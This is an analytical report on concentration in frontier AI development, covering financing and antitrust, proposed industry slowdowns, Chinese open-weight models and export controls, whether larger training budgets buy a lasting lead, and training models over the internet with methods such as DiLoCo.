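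This support can keep development distributed while leaving hardware very concentrated. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share. The cloud companies therefore have no direct say over how Anthropic develops AI. But if a few of them stopped financing or supplying independent developers, several of those developers could be in trouble at once.

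US antitrust law gives rival developers only limited protection. Authorities can challenge a merger between leading developers or a contract that shuts others out, but a company may legally become a monopoly by making a better product. If a developer's rivals ran out of money, the law would not oblige anyone to keep them in business. Authorities may even allow a failing company to sell itself to a competitor if it has no other realistic buyer.

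### Changes in the lead

OpenAI's early lead evidently did not prevent others from reaching the frontier. Its GPT-4 ranked first in 2023 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro narrowly took first place, with 154 points to 151 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenAI led again in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra.

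The index is weaker evidence that the frontier is open to newcomers, because the lead passed between companies that already had enormous resources. A single score also hides differences between tasks, and companies may have stronger models that they have not released. The index does not measure commercial success either. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

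Some customers switch very quickly. OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies' models rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker. The *Journal* based these figures on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use models from many companies. Its customers probably find switching unusually easy. A company that has trained its staff and built its software around one model is likely to switch more slowly, as Korinek and Vipra expected when they wrote about inertia.

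Fast switching makes it easier to overtake the leader, but it does not necessarily mean the market can support more developers. Customers who always move to the best model raise the exponent in the contest between developers, and with a higher exponent fewer firms can survive. Two companies could drive out all the others and still exchange the lead every few months.

### Merging and agreeing to slow down

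Developers could also choose to stop duplicating one another's work. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success. Two companies with similar models might each conclude that the other should help. OpenAI also has much more to give up now than it did in 2018. Investors have paid for a share of its future profits, and it has computing contracts that it would presumably still have to honour if it stopped competing. A full merger would also need the rival's consent, which at Anthropic would depend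 on the founders and on a trust that elects most of the board and has no financial interest in the company. If the two largest independent developers agreed to merge, competition authorities would almost certainly investigate.

The companies would remain separate under an agreement to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such an agreement in September 2026, citing the risks of misuse, economic disruption and losing control of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed that the industry should pace itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to accept outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

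The contest between three developers helps to explain this reluctance to act alone. With $90 billion to share, each spends $30 billion on research and breaks even. If all three cut spending to $15 billion, their shares stay the same and each makes a profit of $15 billion. But if one secretly returns to $30 billion, its share rises to 59% and its profit to about $23 billion, while the other two make less than $4 billion each. Each developer would therefore prefer an agreement to the race but would be tempted to break it. Outside evaluators could make violations easier to notice.

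The same figures would give competition authorities reason to be suspicious. Together, the companies would gain $45 billion a year by slowing down, even if the risks they cited did not exist, and their customers would wait longer for better models. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the country's four largest carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case. An appeal to safety might not help, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures. The Court held that members could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

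The 1984 law that reduced the legal risk of joint research for American companies would probably not cover an agreement to do less research. Competitors can share the results of safety tests with less legal risk, and each can adopt the same precautions independently. American companies may also lobby together for a rule that would slow them all down. If Congress passed such a rule, developers could obey it without an agreement among themselves, and a company that broke it would face a penalty.

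## Open-weight models and whether more spending buys a lasting lead

An agreement between American developers to slow down would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the weights of models not far behind the American ones. These companies have fewer chips and charge much less. If they can stay within a few months of the leaders, anyone with suitable hardware can soon run models as good as those the leaders sell today, and a bigger research budget buys only a temporary lead. But if small differences between models matter a lot, the leaders could keep most of the revenue, and much of the power, even if their lead is short.

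### The open-weight developers of late 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It published the weights in November 2026. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the model the world's largest of its kind. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Other leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that in October the American companies Nvidia and Reflection released open models for businesses to run on their own servers.

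Chinese models lead by most measures of popularity. They accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua. A later Hugging Face survey counted more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Chinese ministry figures show that the country's open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. That exceeds the world's population, so many of these must be repeat downloads by automated systems.

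Figures for actual use are more informative. People's Daily reports that OpenRouter customers put 119.1 trillion tokens through Chinese models in one week of November, and that these models had ranked first for 29 weeks. But that is only about 17 trillion tokens a day, while the newspaper puts total daily use in China at more than 500 trillion. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models, so its rankings may exaggerate how far Chinese models have spread among foreign businesses.

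### Why companies give their weights away

Publishing weights attracts users who would not send their data to a Chinese company but will run its model on their own servers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that openness has brought Chinese developers trust, brand recognition and worldwide use, but reduced their revenue. These developers also had less revenue to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic because they started later. Korinek and Vipra gave a similar explanation for Meta's decision to publish Llama.

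A shortage of chips makes this strategy more attractive. US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips, and a company that sells access to a closed model needs enough chips to serve every customer. If a developer publishes the weights instead, customers and cloud companies can supply the chips for inference, and the developer can keep more of its own for training.

The shortage also encourages efficient design. DeepSeek helped popularise the "mixture of experts", which uses only a small part of a large network for each token. Moonshot claims that its changes to design and training raised computing efficiency by 250% for Kimi K3.

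Developers can still earn money from related services, such as the cloud inference, platforms for AI agents and fine-tuning that People's Daily lists. Alibaba rents out servers and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit when a free model increases demand for computing. A start-up without such a business is in a weaker position, because other companies may be able to host its model and undercut it. Suppose it costs $20 a year to serve a customer, and the developer needs another $10 to recover the cost of training. A host that paid nothing for the training can charge $21 and make a profit, but the developer would lose money at that price. The developer needs customers who prefer to buy from the model's maker, or investors willing to wait.

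### Who uses open models

The display manufacturer BOE built its own model on Chinese open-weight models, adding its engineering knowledge and production data. Its factories use the model to help find and repair defects in display panels. AI Singapore, a national research programme, worked with Alibaba to adapt Qwen to Southeast Asian languages. A large developer abroad has little reason to specialise in either task, but BOE and AI Singapore could do so without paying to train a model from scratch.

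American companies have similar reasons. Ramp, a financial software company, and the accounting firm EY are tuning Nvidia's models to work with financial documents, according to PYMNTS. *AI wars*, a column in the Hindustan Times, claims that some of the largest American companies use Chinese models to save money and keep their data away from the big American laboratories. The column doesn't name them, so it is weak evidence of how common this is.

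Open models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones for some uses, according to the Hugging Face survey. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and did better in a test of designing a web page from a single request. However, prices per token can mislead because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same job.

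### What the Chinese state contributes and restricts

In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that the world should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that Chinese policy formally gives development and security equal weight, and that the government had not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

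Chinese state funding varies between developers. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work, and Alibaba can support Qwen from its other businesses. In 2025, Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, took investment from funds owned by several Chinese cities. China's national chip fund helps all of them indirectly if it improves the domestic supply of hardware. So private companies bear much of the cost of a strategy that also increases China's influence abroad.

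In the summer, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including unpublished weights, if the model met any of three conditions:

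- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had passed this threshold, including Kimi K3. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).
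- It ranks among the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or some other measure. The draft does not specify whose ranking counts.

The draft would not end open releases. A ministry spokesperson said the controls would exempt technology already in the public domain and that open-source work would qualify for automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models over the internet (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). But the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that companies cannot yet rely on these concessions, while the duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*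 that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, although it has not done so.

Some companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but first reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had found that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. A developer cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded, so it has to take such precautions before release.

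Foreign users can therefore keep the models they have, but they depend on a few Chinese companies and the Chinese government for better ones. American open models reduce this dependence if they are good enough.

### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score on a set of tests and find when a closed model first scored as high. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch's October 2025 estimate that open models were around three months behind on average. The Hugging Face survey, which used a different combined ranking, put the lag at two to five months.

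According to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), the engineer Sebastian Raschka counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier release of a closed model that scores at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He uses one fixed version of the index so that changes in the tests do not distort comparisons over time. On this measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

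Measuring the lag on the day an open model is released understates how far behind open models usually are. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, but Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. If a new open model arrived every three months and was 64 days behind on release, the average lag would be about 110 days. Open models are even further behind the models laboratories use internally, because laboratories test models before releasing them and withhold some altogether.

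The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's fixed index, 92% of Claude Fable 5.2's 368. On the current Artificial Analysis index, it scored 47 to Fable's 65, or 72%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article also reports that Epoch AI estimates the gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months.

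Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American developers have also made distillation more difficult. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation, but if it does, the leaders can lengthen the lag by protecting their models better as well as by spending more.

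### Why a spending advantage might shrink

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that extra spending on training will matter less and less. They are researchers at MIT, and a "meek" model is one whose developer has a small budget. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a language model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. In their model, loss *L* falls as a power of the training computation *C*:

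*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.7, because nobody can predict every word that a writer will choose. Each tenfold increase in computation removes 30% of the loss above that level, so the reductions get smaller. A tenfold increase from 10²⁰ operations lowers a developer's loss by 0.26, while the same increase from 2 × 10²⁵, the size of the largest Chinese runs, lowers it by only 0.04.

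Suppose two developers each start with a budget of $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One keeps its budget fixed, and the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware improvements provide 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The first developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year, and the second's by 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14.

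Both have an avoidable loss of 1070 × (10²⁰)^(−0.155), or 0.85, at the start. After *t* years the gap between them is

0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*)).

| Years | Avoidable loss, fixed budget | Avoidable loss, growing budget | Gap | Larger budget as a multiple of the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 13 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 67 |
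| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 580 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 336,000 |

Avoidable loss falls by about 19% a year on the fixed budget and 34% on the growing one. At first the bigger spender improves faster and pulls ahead. Later it has so little avoidable loss left that 34% of it is less than 19% of its rival's, and the gap narrows. As continuous rates, the two declines are 0.212 and 0.409 a year, so the gap peaks after

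ln(0.409/0.212) / (0.409 − 0.212) ≈ 3.3 years.

Murray's summary for MIT's business school, *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years, but the paper's own formula and values give 3.3 years. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, which an earlier study of language models found, the peak comes after roughly a decade.

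The growth in spending cannot continue for long. Gundlach and colleagues place the $1,000 starting point in about 2017, so the growing budget would reach $336 million for a single model in 2027. By 2037 it would reach $113 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy. If the leader stopped increasing its budget, the gap would still close, because both developers would keep benefiting from better hardware and algorithms.

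People who only want to run a model catch up much faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. Training a model of the right quality takes computation proportional to the square of its size, and better algorithms multiply effective compute by another 2.8 each year. The effective compute behind the best model the user can afford to run therefore grows about 227-fold a year (9² × 2.8). The leader's grows only 14-fold, so the user can eventually run the leading model itself, given access to it. Open weights provide that access without the owner's permission, whereas a closed developer can charge more or refuse.

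### How much support the argument has

Gundlach and colleagues compared models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models available, and found that the difference in test scores had narrowed quickly. This supports their prediction about running models. For training, they had only a rough proxy, the number of parameters, and the results were inconclusive. The gap between small models and the best ones seemed to be constant or growing. It had been largest in 2023–24, although they had calculated that it would peak in about 2027.

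The success of Chinese open-weight developers is not good evidence for the argument either. In the model, a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind the leader every year. After ten years, it has the effective compute that the leader had after 5.2 years, and its lag of 4.8 years is growing by almost six months a year. Real open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders because their spending grew too, because they learned from the leaders' models, or both. A small laboratory that could do neither would be years behind.

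It is also unclear how large a loss gap of 0.09 is. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the gap by calculating how many tokens of human text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5% chance of error, the number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 30 after ten years. Thirty tokens is a sentence or two, so the ideal observer could still tell the models apart quite easily, but a real person would need much more text.

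Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not apply to newer ways of training. They assume that all developers train on the same kind of human text, which limits what AI models can learn. In reinforcement learning, an AI model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, so it can develop skills that the text does not contain. A developer can also use one AI model to write training data for the next. In both cases, a larger budget may buy different skills as well as better predictions. Adversarial uses are another exception, because an opponent can look for the rare situations that a slightly weaker AI model handles badly.

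### Measures on which the gap closes and measures on which it does not

Fogelson and colleagues, whose team includes all three authors of the first paper, examine which measures of performance make the gap disappear. They consider any measure *P*(*C*) that changes smoothly with effective compute and never gets worse as compute increases. If one developer's compute grows by a factor *a* each year and another's by a larger factor *b*, the gap closes when

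*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀)

approaches zero over time.

This always happens when the measure has an upper limit. Nobody can score more than 100% on a test, so the leader gets close to the maximum first and the follower approaches it later.

If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only when *P* grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This result assumes that the growth of *P* eventually follows a regular pattern. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are *t* log *b* + log *C*₀ and *t* log *a* + log *C*₀, which move further apart every year. If we take logarithms again, the difference settles at log(log *b*/log *a*). With yearly factors of 14 and 3.92, this permanent difference is about 0.66.

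Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log *C*, which would rise only from 3.83 to 4.52 if a developer squared its compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations. A measure without an upper limit will therefore usually preserve the leader's advantage or increase it.

The same ability can fall into either category, depending on the user. One software engineer checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so she will eventually notice little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. Another engineer wants to give the AI the longest job it can finish with acceptable reliability, and there is no limit to how long a job can be.

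A calculation shows how far the two measures can diverge. If a model makes an error with probability *ε* at each independent step, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. The longest task it completes at least half the time has about 0.69/*ε* steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Suppose both developers start with an error rate of 5% per step, and this rate falls in proportion to avoidable loss.

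| Years | Success on a 10-step task, fixed budget | Success on a 10-step task, growing budget | Longest task at even odds, fixed budget | Longest task at even odds, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 14 steps | 14 steps |
| 5 | 84% | 94% | 40 steps | 107 steps |
| 10 | 94% | 99% | 115 steps | 828 steps |
| 15 | 98% | 99.9% | 332 steps | 6,400 steps |

The bigger spender's advantage on the short task shrinks from 10 percentage points after five years to 2 after fifteen. Over the same period, the longest task it can manage grows from about three times as long as its rival's to 19 times as long. Real errors are not independent, and a model that can notice and correct its mistakes will manage longer tasks than the formula predicts, but the contrast between short and long tasks does not depend on the exact numbers.

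Fogelson and colleagues make a similar comparison using METR's measurements. They assume that the length of software task a leading model completes half the time doubles every seven months, and that a developer with a fixed budget progresses at 55% of that rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Their published code gives the leader an advantage on one-hour tasks of 33 percentage points at the end of 2026 and under 3 points in early 2033, so the advantage is large for several years before it shrinks. Over the same period, the difference in task length grows from about 8 hours to 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work. They call these figures stylised estimates rather than forecasts.

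The theory also assumes that some progress in algorithms and hardware reaches everyone. If leading companies keep more of their discoveries secret, the follower will take longer to catch up, even on measures with an upper limit. The theory does not cover contests in which only rank matters, such as a contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. The leader could win every such contest even if its advantage became tiny.

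### What buyers and governments want from a lead

In routine work such as reading invoices, a better model is worth only the cost of the mistakes it prevents. A task that needs 100,000 tokens of output would cost $5 at the list price of Claude Fable 5 and $0.44 at that of GLM-5.2. If the expensive model succeeded 95% of the time and the cheap one 90%, the extra $4.56 would be justified only if each failure cost more than about $91. An invoice error that a clerk can correct in five minutes costs much less than that, but a faulty payment system costs far more.

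Customers with long or difficult jobs have more reason to pay for the leading model. Many businesses that write software with AI chose Anthropic although much cheaper open models were only months behind, so they evidently valued that lead, or Anthropic's service and reliability. If software and research account for most AI spending, a few developers could keep most of the revenue while open models handle most of the ordinary work.

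Governments care about both kinds of measure. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a certain amount of help, and once a cheap model can provide it, a better model adds much less to the danger. Spending by a responsible developer cannot prevent others from reaching that threshold. Export controls on chips may delay them, but Fogelson and colleagues expect the effect to wear off as hardware and algorithms improve, unless the controlled country stops progressing altogether.

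In cyber warfare, a model's advantage depends more on how it compares with the opponent's. An attacker with a slightly better model may find flaws that the defender's model misses, so a government has a reason to keep paying for even a small lead. China's draft export controls use both fixed and relative tests. Ordinary models will eventually exceed the fixed thresholds for operations and parameters, but the top-ten test will always apply to the current leaders.

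Governments have not decided how large a lead is enough. Some people in Washington want the United States to get further ahead of China before slowing down. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes what happened when Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked some of them how far ahead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. Test scores cannot settle the question, because officials also worry about advantages that the tests may not capture. A government that thinks this way will support more spending on frontier AI however large the measured gap is.

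A temporary lead can still be useful if its holder uses the time well. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", when only a few organisations have a dangerous ability and can prepare for many others to gain it. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive security work, which gave them a chance to repair flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. If open models are three months behind, defenders have about three months to find and repair such flaws, and many organisations take longer than that to update their systems.

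## Training one model on computers in many places

Most open-weight models come from companies that could afford to own or rent a large data centre. If many people could pool their computers, they might train a model that none of them could pay for alone, and development itself would become more distributed. Several groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections, but their largest finished run used roughly a thousandth of the computing used to train a frontier model of 2025. A lack of money now seems to hold them back more than the technology does.

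### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

Developers usually divide the work through data-parallel training, in which each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. The machine then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's errors. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical.

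A model with 10 billion parameters has a gradient of 10 billion numbers. At two bytes each, the gradient is 20 GB and takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. Equipment in an AI data centre can send it in 0.4 seconds, at 400 gigabits per second, while a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second needs about 44 minutes. The machines training the model must wait for each exchange of gradients to finish before they start the next batch. In a run with 100,000 updates, they would spend 185 days on exchanges at 1 gigabit per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years to train this way over home connections.

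Failures are another problem, because one broken machine can stop all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. A data centre's staff can swap in a spare machine and restart from a saved copy, but people at home may switch off their computers at any time.

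### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind paper, let machines work alone for long periods between exchanges. A "worker" in their method can be one machine or a whole data centre. Each round has five steps:

1. Every worker starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data, usually for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
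3. Each worker subtracts its final parameters from the starting ones, and the workers average these differences.
4. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared model. It also continues part of the movement from earlier rounds, which worked better than simple averaging.
5. Every worker receives the new model, and the next round begins.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers finish with 0.90 and 0.80. The average difference is 0.15, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.85. If earlier rounds had also lowered it, the outer update would set it slightly below 0.85.

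Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold. The run of 100,000 steps would then need only 200 exchanges, which would take about nine hours in total instead of 185 days.

In early experiments, the loss of quality seemed small. With eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better predictions of text). Ordinary data-parallel training with the same data and computing reached 15.30. A slower method, which made eight times as many updates from smaller batches, did better than both, at 14.72. Synchronising the workers every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. But the largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters.

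When workers train separately, their models diverge, and averaging the models does not fully make up for this. Epoch AI cites a later study in which going from one worker to eight hurt the model as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computing as a centralised one. Douillard and colleagues found that extra workers generally improved the model, but each one also added data and computing, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the work.

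Developers can also make each exchange smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had their workers send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so each group of 4,096 took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The workers saved what they had left out and added most of it to the next update. Because they also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400.

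All these methods require each worker to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers if the model is large. Avraham and colleagues instead divided a model's layers into seven stages, and each participant's machine held one. Each machine compressed its results about 100-fold and sent them to a machine holding the next stage. This arrangement suits larger models better, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the size of the messages but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

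### The largest runs over the internet

The next table compares five public runs. The figures for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B come from Lidin and colleagues, and those for Pluralis-8B come from Avraham and colleagues. Cruz reports the figures for the fifth run, his own company's, in *Orion-100B*. The last column uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token.

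| Run and developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 machines, approved in advance | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, on Nous Research's Psyche network | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved in advance | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | at least 70, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ |
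| Orion-100B, Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 rented chips | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines | 2.6 × 10²² |

All five sent their updates over the internet, but mostly between professional machines. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. His own company's chips were in five American data centres. Pluralis-8B, however, relied mainly on consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, its machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. An earlier public run by Pluralis used more than 1,700 such cards to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

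Prime Intellect trained its later models differently. For INTELLECT-2, it used reinforcement learning to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines contributing. It trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

Covenant-72B beat INTELLECT-1 and an early version of Consilience on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.1%, against 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2% for Consilience, which is no better than guessing among four answers. Covenant-72B also narrowly beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU, but Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests, having trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B benefited from newer training data. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might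 find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Lidin and colleagues report that in each round their workers computed for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for only 70 seconds, with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits per second and download speeds of at most 500. These figures are hard to reconcile. By the compression arithmetic above, each update was about 2 GB, so uploading one would take over two minutes and downloading 19 others about ten. The speed limits may have applied to each chip rather than to a participant's whole connection. If not, the machines were computing about two-thirds of the time rather than the reported 94.5%.

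Orion-100B has the most parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days because of the cost. At the run's average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, it would have taken almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on. The run is evidence that the software can handle a model of this size, but it does not show that anyone would pay to finish training one.

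In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which followed in March 2026, did little to narrow that gap and used about 40 times less computing than the largest Chinese runs. Epoch AI found that the computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that they would because few projects could gather enough chips.

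The training runs of 2026 support that doubt. Epoch AI's range for the largest runs of 2025 extended to 6 × 10²³ operations, so another 20-fold increase would mean a run of about 10²⁵ by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B did not exceed the 2025 range, and Pluralis-8B was much smaller. A single big project could still restore the trend, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan for one.

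### When one company links its own sites

Large companies also spread a training run over several sites, but they do it because they cannot always get enough electricity at one. Epoch AI found at most about 800 megawatts of spare capacity at any one American gas power station, while the largest training clusters may need 10,000 megawatts by 2030. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process.

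Epoch AI worked out how a company could divide a 10-gigawatt training run among 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would need a 4,800 km optical fibre network carrying 6 petabits per second, 100 million times the speed of a home upload. They could then exchange gradients after every batch, as in ordinary training, and the run would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build.

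Companies already do this on a smaller scale. Lockwood's *multicluster training* reports that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 km apart, and that OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5. A newer version of DiLoCo also lets the other sites continue when one fails. The sites send updates to a central synchroniser without waiting for one another, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). In one test, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions required connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

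As with Gemini 2.5, this spreads out the hardware but leaves the company in control. Better methods for training across distant sites may help the largest developers most, since they could then build wherever there is electricity. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get enough power there. Each additional site needs its own permits and staff, and each link between sites adds a possible point of failure.

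### Who pays for an internet run

People need a reason to bear the cost of contributing computers to a training run over the internet, and some will do it for a good cause. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Epoch AI calculates that a network this powerful could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Volunteers may be less willing to help train a model that is no better than one they can download for free.

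Covenant AI's participants received cryptocurrency through Bittensor, a blockchain network for AI projects. A program called Gauntlet checked that they had done the work by testing whether each update reduced the model's errors on a sample of text. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, which made copying someone else's update less profitable. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and about 17 had theirs accepted.

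Cryptocurrency rewards can attract a lot of hardware. Epoch AI values the equipment behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt AI data centre. But tokens have value only while people want to buy them, so a project that pays contributors in tokens can lose its funding when the price falls, even if the training is going well.

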